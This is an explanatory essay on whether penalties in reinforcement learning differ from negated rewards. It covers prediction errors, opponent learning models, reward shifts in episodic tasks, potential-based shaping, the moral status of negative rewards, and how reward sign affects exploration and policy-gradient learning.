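# Are penalties in reinforcement learning negated rewards or separate signals?

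## What does it mean to call a penalty a negated reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, learns by trial and error from a reward, a number it receives after each step. The reward can be positive, zero or negative, and a designer who wants to discourage something usually adds a negative term to it, called a penalty. Animals and people also learn from unpleasant events, such as a shock or a loss of money, which are usually called punishments. Standard reinforcement learning has no separate mechanism for penalties or punishments and treats a bad outcome as a negative reward.

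Suppose a delivery robot earns +1 for each parcel it delivers and loses 10 whenever it hits a person. A day with thirty deliveries and one collision scores 20, and so does a day with twenty deliveries and no collision. An algorithm that works only on totals treats the two days as equally good, because the collision offsets ten deliveries. Most people would say an injury is a different kind of thing from ten undelivered parcels. Whether that difference affects what the robot learns and does depends on which part of the robot one looks at.

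### The basic quantities

In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) allow states and actions to be long lists of numbers, but say rewards are "always single numbers". Their recycling robot gets +1 for each empty can it collects and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. They also suggest negative rewards for bumping into things and for being yelled at. All these positive and negative rewards are added into one sum.

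The sum is the return: all the rewards from now on, with later ones usually discounted by a factor γ per step.

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The value of a state is the return the agent expects from there. One of the book's examples is a grid of 25 squares on which moving into the edge gives a reward of −1 and leaving one special square gives 10. For an agent that moves at random, with γ at 0.9, the special square has a value of 8.8. This is less than the immediate reward of 10 because the agent then lands near an edge and keeps running into it. The 8.8 combines the 10 with the penalties for hitting the edge, and nobody can recover the separate amounts from it.

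Agents learn values from prediction errors, the outcome received minus the outcome expected. Palminteri and Pessiglione, in *Opponent Brain Systems for Reward and Punishment Learning*, give the simplest version, in which V is the current value, r the outcome and α a learning rate:

$$\delta = r - V, \qquad V \leftarrow V + \alpha\delta$$

If the robot values a street at 0.5, gets an outcome of −1 and has a learning rate of 0.1, then the error is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 and the new value is 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1.5) = 0.35. The arithmetic doesn't change when r is negative, and Palminteri and Pessiglione see no reason in principle why it should. In tasks with several steps, the error also includes the change in what the agent expects from later steps.

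Other agents adjust their behaviour directly. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a policy gradient rule changes the policy's parameters θ after each action:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G - b)\,\nabla \ln \pi(a \mid s, \theta)$$

The last factor points in the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. The baseline b is a reference level subtracted from the return G, and the difference, G − b, is the advantage. The update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. So a return of −3 against a baseline of −5 makes an action more likely, even though penalties outweighed rewards after it. Sutton and Barto prove that any baseline that doesn't vary with the action leaves the average update unchanged.

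In *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) criticize these algorithms for giving punishment "no special treatment."

### Four outcomes that everyday speech runs together

A delivery robot's round can go badly because the robot hits someone, which is receiving something bad, or because a customer is out and the parcel earns nothing, which is failing to receive something good. If a pedestrian steps back just in time, the robot is spared something bad, and the everyday word for that is relief. The round can also turn out worse than expected. This description compares an event with a forecast, so it can apply to a collision, a missed delivery or even a decent day's work.

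An experimental task that Palminteri and Pessiglione describe pulls these apart. People choose between two symbols. In some pairs the better symbol wins a point 80% of the time and otherwise yields nothing. In others the better symbol loses a point 20% of the time and otherwise yields nothing. For someone who has learned the odds and always picks the better symbol, the prediction errors work out like this:

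| What happens | Expected | Received | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins a point | +0.8 | +1 | +0.2 |
| Fails to win | +0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Loses a point | −0.2 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Is spared a loss | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |

An outcome of zero produces a negative error in pairs where the learner can win and a positive error in pairs where it can lose. Failing to win and losing produce the same error, so a learner that receives only the error cannot distinguish them.

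The error can also differ in sign from the reward. A robot that expects three parcels from a street and delivers one has a reward of +1 and an error of −2. In Sutton and Barto's golf example, every stroke has a reward of −1, so a golfer who expects to need six strokes and needs five has a return of −5 and an error of +1. *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence* reports an experiment in which people largely neglected punishments while learning what to do. It points out that a punishment counted as zero would still discourage an action, since zero is well below what people had come to expect from acting correctly.

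Relief is unusual because it comes when nothing happens. Once a person reliably avoids a loss, no further event reinforces the avoidance. People still learn no worse from losses than from gains, although a basic model predicts that they should. *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues, 2015) proposes that people compare each outcome with the average for the situation, so getting nothing counts as a gain where losses are normal. In the experiment testing this, one symbol lost money a quarter of the time, averaging −12.5 cents, and was the better of its pair during learning. Another won money a quarter of the time, averaging +12.5 cents, and was the worse of its pair. When people could see the outcomes of both options in a pair, the fitted model gave the losing symbol a value of +4.9 cents and the winning one −4.8. These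 values are model estimates, but in a later test people did choose the losing symbol more often than the winning one.

Physiological evidence points in the same direction. *Omissions of threat trigger subjective relief and prediction error-like signaling* (Willems, Van Oudenhove and Vervliet, 2025) links the absence of an expected threat to feelings of relief and to brain signals resembling prediction errors. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner* reports that dopamine neurons in mice, whose firing tracks prediction errors, fired slightly more when an expected puff of air didn't come.

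"Negative prediction error" can mean different things in different papers. *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?* uses an aversive prediction error that goes up when something bad arrives unexpectedly, the opposite of the convention above. Huang and Yu (2014), in *The feedback-related negativity reflects "more or less" prediction error*, studied an electrical brain response that researchers had linked to outcomes worse than expected. It was more negative for a missed win than for a win, but also more negative for a missed loss than for a loss. They suggest that the response reflects getting less of something than expected, whether that thing is good or bad. This would include a missed loss, even though it is better than expected.

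### Teaching signal, stored value and choice

Whether a penalty is a negated reward is three questions, and their answers can differ. The first is whether the signal the agent learns from is one number or two. The second is whether the agent stores what it has learned as one value or two. The third is whether it chooses actions by adding rewards and penalties together or by giving one priority over the other.

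Suppose the robot can take two routes. With a shortcut through a market, it delivers three parcels on average but has a one-in-ten chance of hitting someone. With a quiet road, it delivers two parcels at no risk. If the penalty for hitting someone is 10, the shortcut has an expected penalty of 1, so both routes are worth 2.

In the textbook design, a single number, the prediction error, trains both the critic, which holds the values, and the actor, which holds the policy. Sutton and Barto speak of credit for reward when the error is positive and blame for punishment when it is negative. They also distinguish the reward signal, which defines the task, from the reinforcement signal, which drives the learning, so specifying one reward does not determine how many signals the agent learns from. The alternative is to keep two signals from the start. *Computational reinforcement learning, reward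 (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders* discusses one such scheme, valence-partitioned reinforcement learning, which represents good and bad outcomes separately.

*Avoiding Confusion between Predictors and Inhibitors in Value Function Approximation* (2013) proposes using one predictor for future reward and another for future punishment, neither of which goes below zero. The robot would then store a reward of 3 and a punishment of 1 for the shortcut, and 2 and 0 for the quiet road. With a single value, it would store 2 for both.

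Two stores don't require two teaching signals. In the Opponent Actor Learning model (OpAL) of Collins and Frank, which imitates two pathways in a brain region that helps to select actions, one prediction error trains two opposing actors. *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency* describes a "Go" actor that promotes an action in proportion to its relative benefit and a "No Go" actor that suppresses it in proportion to its relative cost, or disappointment. *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* gives the updates:

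$$G \leftarrow G + \alpha G\delta, \qquad N \leftarrow N - \alpha N\delta$$

G here is the strength of Go, not the return. A positive error strengthens Go and weakens No Go, and a negative error does the opposite. But a missed parcel and a collision both make the error negative, so No Go reflects all outcomes that were worse than expected, not only harmful ones.

*Learning the payoffs and costs of actions* shows that if an action repeatedly brings first a cost and then a payoff, both of OpAL's weights shrink to zero, so they keep no record of either. In each round, an error of −d followed by one of +d multiplies each weight by (1 − αd)(1 + αd) = 1 − α²d², which is less than one for any modest step.

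A later model changes the rule so that the two stores do separate gains from losses. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* writes it as

$$\Delta G = \alpha f(\delta) - \lambda G, \qquad \Delta N = \alpha f(-\delta) - \lambda N$$

where f leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a factor ε, and λ makes both stores fade. Take α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, and ignore the fading. An error of +2 raises G by 0.2 and lowers N by 0.1. An error of −2 lowers G by 0.1 and raises N by 0.2. After the pair, both stand 0.1 higher, while a single value trained on the same two errors is back where it started. If an action brings a gain half the time and a loss half the time, G settles at the size of the gain and N at the size of the loss, though only for certain parameters.

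A penalty can also differ from a negated reward in how it affects the agent's choice of action. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues describe two earlier designs. Lowe and Ziemke kept separate values for reward and punishment, then merged them into one action value in which a higher punishment value inhibits the reward value. Balkenius and Winberg gave a maze-solving agent a module called Punish that suppresses actions with known bad outcomes. In the robot example, subtracting penalties from rewards makes the two routes tie, so one extra parcel on the shortcut would make the robot choose it. A veto on any route with an expected harm above 0.5 would exclude the shortcut however many parcels were waiting there, much as a constraint on the robot's costs would.

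The three levels are not fully independent. A veto needs a stored measure of harm, which a single blended value doesn't provide. But storing gains and harms separately may change nothing. The return is a sum, so for any fixed policy, expected gains minus expected harms equal the ordinary value if both are discounted at the same rate. An agent that learns the two parts accurately and then subtracts them is back at 2 against 2. The split matters if the two parts are learned at different speeds, discounted differently, or combined other than by subtraction.

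Humans may learn about reward and punishment in separate streams and combine them when they choose. *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* points to evidence for this, although many economic models assume a single dimension of value. Even if the brain has an opponent system for punishment, that would not settle whether people use a single scale when they choose.

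### One scale or two

Putting rewards and penalties on one scale makes trade-offs explicit. A delivery robot puts people at some risk whenever it leaves the depot, and someone has to decide how much risk a parcel justifies. With +1 for a delivery and −10 for a collision, a one-in-ten chance of a collision is an even trade for one parcel. That rate is appalling, but anyone can work it out from the specification and change the 10 to 100,000. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk, in a passage that *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes and disputes. Single rewards also require less computation and are easier to interpret, according to *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024).

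A simple argument for two scales is that they keep gains from hiding harms. If a robot speeds up and delivers fifteen more parcels a day but has one more collision, one scale shows only a 5-point improvement, while two scales show its supervisor that it delivered more parcels and hurt more people. Researchers still build agents with two scales, as in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* acknowledges that several numbers evaluate an agent's behavior more fully, but they are harder to design and compute with, and the designer still has to balance them against each other.

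## Does the sign of a reward change what the best behaviour is?

In a task that never ends, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the best policy, even if it turns all the penalties into positive rewards. If the agent can end the task early, the same change can make a harmful policy the best one, or stop a harmful policy from being the best.

### Why a shift usually changes nothing

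Suppose the delivery robot works forever and someone adds a constant c to its reward at every step. The new return is

$$G'_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k (R_{t+k+1} + c) = G_t + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every policy by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same. Suppose a robot's rewards range from −10 for a collision to +1 for a delivery. Adding 11 to each reward changes the range to 1 to 12, so none is negative, but a collision is still 11 worse than a delivery. With γ at 0.9, every policy's value rises by 110. If a cautious policy was worth 2 and a reckless one −3, they are now worth 112 and 107, and the cautious one is still ahead by 5.

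Multiplying every reward by a positive number, such as tripling the original rewards to get 6 and −9, also keeps the ranking. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the ranking, so flipping the sign of every reward is different from shifting them all above zero.

*Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) sketches a proof using the Bellman equation, which sets the value Q of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the value of the best next action, discounted by γ. If Q satisfies the equation for the original rewards, then Q + c/(1 − γ) satisfies it when c is added to every reward, because c + γc/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ). Every action's value rises by the same amount, so the best action in each state does not change.

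The result also covers tasks of fixed length. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, considers an agent that lives for exactly T steps and never gets a positive reward. Adding c to each reward adds Tc to the total whatever the agent does, so the best behaviour stays the same. He mentions one odd exception, an environment that reacts to the number itself. If a robot prints out its last reward and a roboticist smiles at positive numbers and frowns at negative ones, a shift from negative to positive changes what the robot sees.

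All of this is about which policy is best. The sign and size of rewards can still matter a lot for how an agent learns, as *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) points out.

### Tasks that can end early

A shift stops being harmless when the agent's actions affect the number of steps, because a longer route collects the constant more often. Suppose a robot can walk ten steps to a goal worth +1, or take a harmful exit that ends the task after one step and costs 5. Without discounting, the totals are:

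| Reward per step | Ten-step walk | Harmful exit | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −9 | −6 | Exit |
| −0.7 | −6 | −5.7 | Exit |
| −0.6 | −5 | −5.6 | Walk |
| 0 | +1 | −5 | Walk |

For a step reward of r, the walk totals 10r + 1 and the exit r − 5, so the walk is better if r is above −2/3. A designer who chose −1 just to make the robot hurry would therefore make the harmful exit the better choice. The walk is still better at −0.6, so a negative step reward doesn't by itself change the best behaviour. The exit becomes better only when the nine extra steps subtract more than the 6-point difference between reaching the goal and doing the harm.

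A positive step reward causes the opposite problem. At +0.1 per step, a robot that is free to wander does best by never reaching the goal, because the goal reward comes only once. A reward of zero per step causes a milder version of this problem. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a maze robot gets +1 for escaping and zero otherwise, with no discounting. The robot doesn't improve, because a slow escape gets the same total reward as a fast one. The usual remedy is a reward of −1 per step, which favours faster escapes, so a designer can't just remove all step penalties.

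Zero is special in these tasks because it is the reward the agent receives after the task ends. Formally, an ended episode continues forever in an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where every reward is zero. Adding a constant to every reward except that one changes how finishing compares with carrying on. The problem disappears if the designer adds the constant to the absorbing state's reward too. In the example, if the robot received −1 per step and kept receiving it for the nine steps it skipped by exiting, the exit would total −15, which is 6 below the walk's −9. The gap is also 6 when the step reward is zero.

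### Rewards that carry a hidden bias

Researchers sometimes pick a reward formula without deliberately choosing its sign. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert. A network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the agent, and the reward increases with D. One common formula for the reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, while another, log D, is never positive. Both favour actions that look like the expert's, but the first also gives the agent an incentive to prolong the episode, and the second an incentive to end it.

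The effect appears in a task with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator can do the same or go back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. With the positive reward formula and a fully trained discriminator, the step from state 1 to state 2 earns about 0.3, the step to the goal about 0.477, and the step back roughly 0. With γ at 0.99, the expert's route has a return of about 0.77 and the loop about 1.06, so the agent does better by looping. The expert's route would have the higher return only if the step from state 1 to state 2 earned less than about 0.01.

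The bias can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot with an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for every action. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, because a constant positive reward for staying in the episode was most of what it needed to do this. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block as fast as possible, the same reward formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

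A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but this doesn't solve the problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily tells the unskilled agent from the expert, so the rewards are mostly negative and the agent often learns to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. One remedy is to learn a reward for the absorbing state as well, so that the agent finishes early only if the expert did. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) reports a related weakness in rewards learned from people's preferences, where an arbitrary constant can determine whether ending a task is desirable.

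The sign of a reward also matters when a training method scales rewards down. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, using a method that turns each breach of a safety limit into a chance that the episode ends and scales down the reward at that moment. If a breach carries a one-in-two chance of termination, a penalty of −2 for jerky movement counts as only −1. Breaking a safety limit therefore reduces the penalty, and removes it entirely if termination is certain. With the same one-in-two chance, a reward of +2 for smooth movement would shrink to +1, so the breach would leave the robot worse off. The researchers therefore rewrote the penalties for power use, jerky movement and instability as rewards that never go below zero.

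### Which bonuses and penalties leave the best policy alone?

Designers often add small rewards along the way to help an agent learn, which researchers call reward shaping. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that gets a reward of −1 for every move along a row of positions and 100 for reaching the goal. The designer then adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so each round trip gives 1. Without discounting, the bicycle can go back and forth forever, and its total reward grows without limit even if it never reaches the goal.

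In one experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm (quoted by Klassen) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in it:

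$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s′ is the state that follows action a. Giving the bicycle's positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 pays 3 for each move forward and takes 3 for each move back. A round trip now costs 2, the same as with no shaping at all. In general, the potentials along a route cancel and leave only the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

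Potential-based shaping changes an episode's return by the discounted potential of the last state minus the potential of the first. The first state's potential doesn't affect which policy is best, because the agent can't change where it started. In an endless discounted task, the other term shrinks to zero, as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes. If episodes can stop in different states, though, that term can change the best policy. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes the standard remedy, which is to set the potential of the last state to zero.

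A constant shift is a special case of potential-based shaping. Giving every state the potential −c/(1 − γ) makes F equal to c at every step. If the task can end, and the final potential is zero, F is c/(1 − γ) at the last step instead. This equals the discounted total of receiving c at every step forever, so it exactly offsets the constants the agent gives up by finishing. The harmful exit became attractive because shifting the step reward alone leaves out this final term.

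Ng and colleagues also prove that any addition without the potential form may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task. Such an addition can still be harmless in a particular task, as the small step penalty was in the walking example.

The theorem also separates penalties that guide an agent from penalties that change its goal. Suppose a designer gives the state of having just hit someone a potential of −10, and every other state a potential of zero. Without discounting, the robot loses 10 when it hits someone and gets 10 back when it drives on, so the penalty cancels out. A penalty meant to make harm worse for the agent therefore can't take this form. Potentials can, however, give the agent a head start. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without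 them whose initial action values include the potentials. Designers now sometimes use the agent's current value estimates as the potentials, as in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025).

### Is there a natural zero?

Utility theory allows the same shifts and positive rescalings, which suggests that its zero is as arbitrary as a thermometer's. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory comes closer to having a real zero. It assigns desirabilities to propositions, and a proposition's desirability is roughly how welcome it would be as news. A tautology, such as "the robot will hit someone or it won't", is no news, so its desirability is a reasonable place to put zero.

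Jeffrey's main rule is that the desirability of "A or B", for two propositions that can't both be true, is the average of their desirabilities weighted by their probabilities. Applying this to A and its negation, with the tautology at zero, gives

$$P(A)\,U(A) + P(\neg A)\,U(\neg A) = 0$$

If A is good news, not-A must be bad news, and the less likely of the two has a desirability further from zero. Suppose a collision has a probability of 1% and a desirability of −99. Then "no collision" has a desirability of only +1, because the agent already expected it.

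The zero is still partly a convention, because the averaging rule also holds if we add a constant to every desirability. The tautology remains the dividing line between good and bad news, but that line moves with the agent's beliefs. If the chance of a collision rises to one half and the gap between the two outcomes stays at 100, the collision has a desirability of −50 and its absence +50, though neither outcome is any better or worse than before. Jeffrey's zero is therefore more like the expectation in a prediction error than a fixed point between good and bad lives, and a person who has been in constant pain for years gets no bad news on a day when they learn nothing new.

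### Does a minus sign mean suffering?

In Tomasik's example, an agent with a fixed lifetime behaves identically whether its rewards are all negative or all positive. Computer memory stores a number's sign only as a different pattern of bits, and Tomasik finds it absurd that a sign in the code should separate happiness from suffering. Yet for people, pleasure and pain seem to differ in kind and not just in amount, which is puzzling if brains work anything like reinforcement learners.

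Tomasik quotes the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert on a robot whose designers shift all its feelings above zero. If the shift doesn't change the robot's behaviour, it still yells for help when injured, and its pain seems to remain. Tomasik's follow-up essay on the website Reducing Suffering takes a functionalist view, on which experience depends on what a system's states do. On this view, a shift that leaves all the processing the same also leaves the experience the same. In one of the essay's examples, a bad headache, a mild headache, no headache and pleasant music could be valued at −6, −2, −1 and 0, or at 1042, 1046, 1047 and 1048. Both scales lead to the same choices, so the choices don't show which value is neutral.

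Tomasik considers several places to put the zero, including the point at which an agent would be indifferent between having an experience and having none. This fits tasks that can end early, where an agent with only negative rewards ahead does best to end its life as soon as it can, provided ending carries no penalty. He objects that pain and pleasure would still feel different to him if he knew exactly when he would die, and that a simple agent has no concept of death. The agent also learns nothing after the end, so its behaviour depends on the value the programmer initially gave the end state.

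Tomasik prefers an account in terms of avoiding and seeking. An agent has to avoid injury, because one that enjoyed recovering from injuries would seek them out. But the distinction is unclear for simple agents. In the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, for example, it is hard to say whether the agent is seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one. Tomasik also suggests that pain might feel different because other processes accompany it, or because brains handle it with separate systems.

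Animals might also have a natural zero because emotions use energy. The follow-up essay cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng for this claim, which would make it efficient for a brain to keep emotions weak when nothing important is happening. Most programs have no such resting point, since storing a reward of 1,000 takes a computer no more energy than storing a zero. But this explanation is speculative, and a weak signal may not feel neutral.

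I think the argument against reading suffering directly off a minus sign is convincing.

If adding a constant to every reward can change its sign without changing the best behaviour, that undermines counting negative rewards as a measure of suffering. It also undermines the idea that an agent with only positive rewards must be happy. Tomasik suggests using rewards instead of punishments to treat learning agents more humanely, but by his own argument, adding a constant to every reward wouldn't achieve that, though changing how the agent works might. His follow-up essay compares a teacher who gets good results by being entertaining with one who threatens to fail pupils. The pupils' marks may be similar, but their experience is different.

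The functionalist argument covers fewer cases than it may seem to, because it requires the agent's internal processing to stay the same, while the invariance theorem is only about the best policy. A shift in reward that changes how an agent learns, or makes it try to end the episode sooner, is a functional change. Whether such a change matters morally depends on a theory of experience, which the mathematics of reward doesn't supply. The argument also doesn't show that artificial agents can't suffer, or that the difference between pleasure and pain is an illusion.

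## Does the sign of a reward change how an agent learns?

Adding a constant to every reward can affect how fast an agent finds the best policy, or whether it finds it at all, even when the constant doesn't change which policy is best. An agent that is still learning has tried only some actions, and the sign of the rewards it has received affects what it tries next.

### Noise and baselines

Suppose a delivery robot turns left or right at a junction with equal probability, and a single parameter θ sets the balance. A policy gradient update is the reward times the score gradient, the ∇ ln π in the policy gradient formula. Here the score gradient is +0.5 after a left turn and −0.5 after a right turn. If left earns +1 and right earns −1, then both turns push θ up by 0.5 (ignoring the learning rate), so a single trip is enough to move the robot towards left. Adding 10 to both rewards gives very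 different updates:

| Reward for left, right | Update after left | Update after right | Mean update | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| +11, +9 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 | 25 |

The mean update is the same because the extra 10 adds 5 to the update after a left turn and subtracts 5 after a right turn. But a right turn now makes further right turns more likely, and the robot has to average over many trips to discover that left is better. Even after 100 trips, the standard error of the average update is 0.5, as large as the mean.

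A baseline removes this noise. Subtracting 10 from each reward turns 11 and 9 back into +1 and −1. The agent usually estimates the baseline from its own experience, as the value of the current state. Once that estimate is good, the agent learns the same way from rewards of 11 and 9 as from rewards of +1 and −1, because it learns from the advantage.

It is tempting to conclude that rewards averaging zero are always the least noisy. The AI researcher Leo Gao sketched a proof that any shift away from a zero mean adds variance. If the rewards R average zero, g is the score gradient and a designer adds k to every reward, the variance of the update changes by

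$$2k\,E[R g^2] + k^2 E[g^2]$$

For a positive k, the second term is non-negative. Gao assumed the first is too, but it is negative if low rewards tend to come with large score gradients. Suppose the robot already turns left 90% of the time, so the score gradient is +0.1 after left and −0.9 after right. Rewards of +1 for left and −9 for right average zero but give updates of 0.1 and 8.1, with a variance of 5.76. Adding 8 makes the rewards 9 and −1, so both updates are 0.9 and the variance is zero.

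*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula for the baseline with the least variance, E[Rg²]/E[g²], which is −8 in this example. Gao's broader point still holds, because the k² term dominates for large shifts. Adding 100 to the rewards would raise the variance to about 762.

### What one update does to the other actions

Now suppose the robot takes a main road 60% of the time, a side street 30% and a footpath 10%. It has a softmax policy, which gives each route a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. With a learning rate of 1, a reward of +1 for taking the main road changes the three scores by (+0.4, −0.3, −0.1). A penalty of −1 for taking the footpath changes them by (+0.6, +0.3, −0.9). The new probabilities are:

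| | Main road | Side street | Footpath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After rewarding the main road | 74.1% | 18.4% | 7.5% |
| After penalising the footpath | 71.0% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
| After penalising the main road | 43.8% | 44.1% | 12.0% |

Penalising the footpath makes the robot take the main road more often, although it has learned nothing about the main road. The robot also takes the side street less often, so use of the main road rises by more than use of the footpath falls. If the main road were as dangerous as the footpath, the penalty would have pushed the robot towards another harm.

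Unlike a reward, which identifies an action to repeat, a penalty does not identify which action to take instead. When a penalty makes an action less likely, a softmax policy shifts most of the lost probability to actions that were already likely. A penalty on a rare action therefore makes the policy more concentrated, while a penalty on the most likely action spreads it out.

Rewarding one action has the same average effect on learning as penalising every alternative by the same amount. Rewards of 1, 0 and 0 for the three routes give the same average update as rewards of 0, −1 and −1, namely (+0.24, −0.18, −0.06). The choice between reward and penalty matters when the agent learns from few samples, or when a designer penalises one bad action and overlooks another.

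### Early commitment

Lowering the baseline changes an update just as adding a constant to every reward does. Chung and colleagues studied an agent choosing between two options worth 1 and 0, with a baseline of −1. The agent learned as if the options were worth 2 and 1, so whichever option it chose, it became more likely to choose that option again.

Chung and colleagues used natural policy gradient, a variant that in effect divides each update by the probability of the chosen action. In 100 runs of 200 steps, between 5% and 22% of the agents got stuck on the worse option, and larger learning steps trapped more of them. They also proved that such an agent has a positive probability of choosing the worse option forever. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this, because choosing the worse option then makes that option less likely to be chosen again.

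Noise alone doesn't explain the problem. In a second experiment, three options were worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and the agent initially chose the best one less than 1% of the time. The researchers compared two baselines that produce equally noisy updates, one set 0.5 above the minimum-variance baseline and the other 0.5 below it. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best option, though some were slow. With the lower one, some runs settled on the option worth 0.7.

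Some runs got stuck even with the minimum-variance baseline. This baseline can fall below 0.7, the reward for the second-best option, so the agent treats that option as a success and chooses it more often. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. It also appeared in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, where agents with a low baseline got stuck on a policy that reached none of the goals.

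The agent can escape the trap if it keeps trying every action often enough. Chung and colleagues proved that this guarantees convergence to the best option in such choice problems, with any bounded baseline. Ordinary policy gradient also converges in the two-option case, but may take a very long time. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports that a value baseline can ensure convergence to the best policy, and suggests that preventing early commitment may matter more than reducing variance.

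### Exploration when values start at zero

The sign of a reward matters for agents that choose actions by their stored values, because programmers often start all the values at zero. An action the agent has never tried then has a value of zero. Suppose a robot always picks the street with the highest value. If each move gives a reward of -1, the value of any street it has tried drops below zero, so it prefers untried streets. If each move gives a reward of +1, the value of the first street it takes rises above zero, so it keeps taking that street.

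In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved that penalising each action, or changing the initial values, makes it tractable for a learner with no prior information to find a goal. Earlier work had concluded that such a learner could need exponentially many steps, even if every action had a fixed result.

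Koenig and Simmons show in *Exploration with and without a Map* that an agent whose values start at zero and which receives −1 per action needs at most on the order of n³ steps, where n is the number of locations. No algorithm that starts without knowing what its actions do has a better worst case across all layouts, though one that builds a map is much faster in some of them. For 100 locations, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

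Wiewiora's result implies that shifting the rewards, by adding a constant to each one, is equivalent to changing the agent's initial values. With γ at 0.9, subtracting 1 from every reward in an endless task makes an initial value of zero 10 points more optimistic. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extended this result to agents that store their values in neural networks. A negative shift makes untried actions look attractive, while a positive shift makes the agent favor actions it already knows.

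Caution is useful when an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, because it can't test whether an action that looks good really is. In all of Sun and colleagues' experiments with recorded data, a positive shift improved learning and a negative shift impaired it. For simulated robots that could explore, the researchers trained three value networks with shifts of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and picked one network at random for each policy update. This method beat the standard algorithm in all five environments.

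The most surprising result from Sun and colleagues involves Random Network Distillation, which gives an agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations. The bonus is always positive. At the start everything is unfamiliar, so the bonus acts as a positive shift in the reward and encourages the agent to stick with the first things it tries. On five exploration tasks, an agent with the bonus did worse than the same agent without it. When Sun and colleagues subtracted a constant to make the bonus negative everywhere, the agent did better than it had without any bonus. They had no theory for choosing the constant and relied on trial and error.

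### Why mistaken penalties last

Suppose a delivery robot's faulty sensor registers a collision on a safe street, and the robot gets a reward of −10. The robot avoids the street from then on, so it never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate of the street's value. If the sensor instead registers a delivery that didn't happen, the robot returns to the street, earns nothing and corrects the error.

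In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) argue that people and organisations can seem averse to risk and resistant to change because they learn by repeating what succeeded. Learning this way creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and new ones, which they call the hot stove effect. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but also makes the learner persist longer with options that really are bad.

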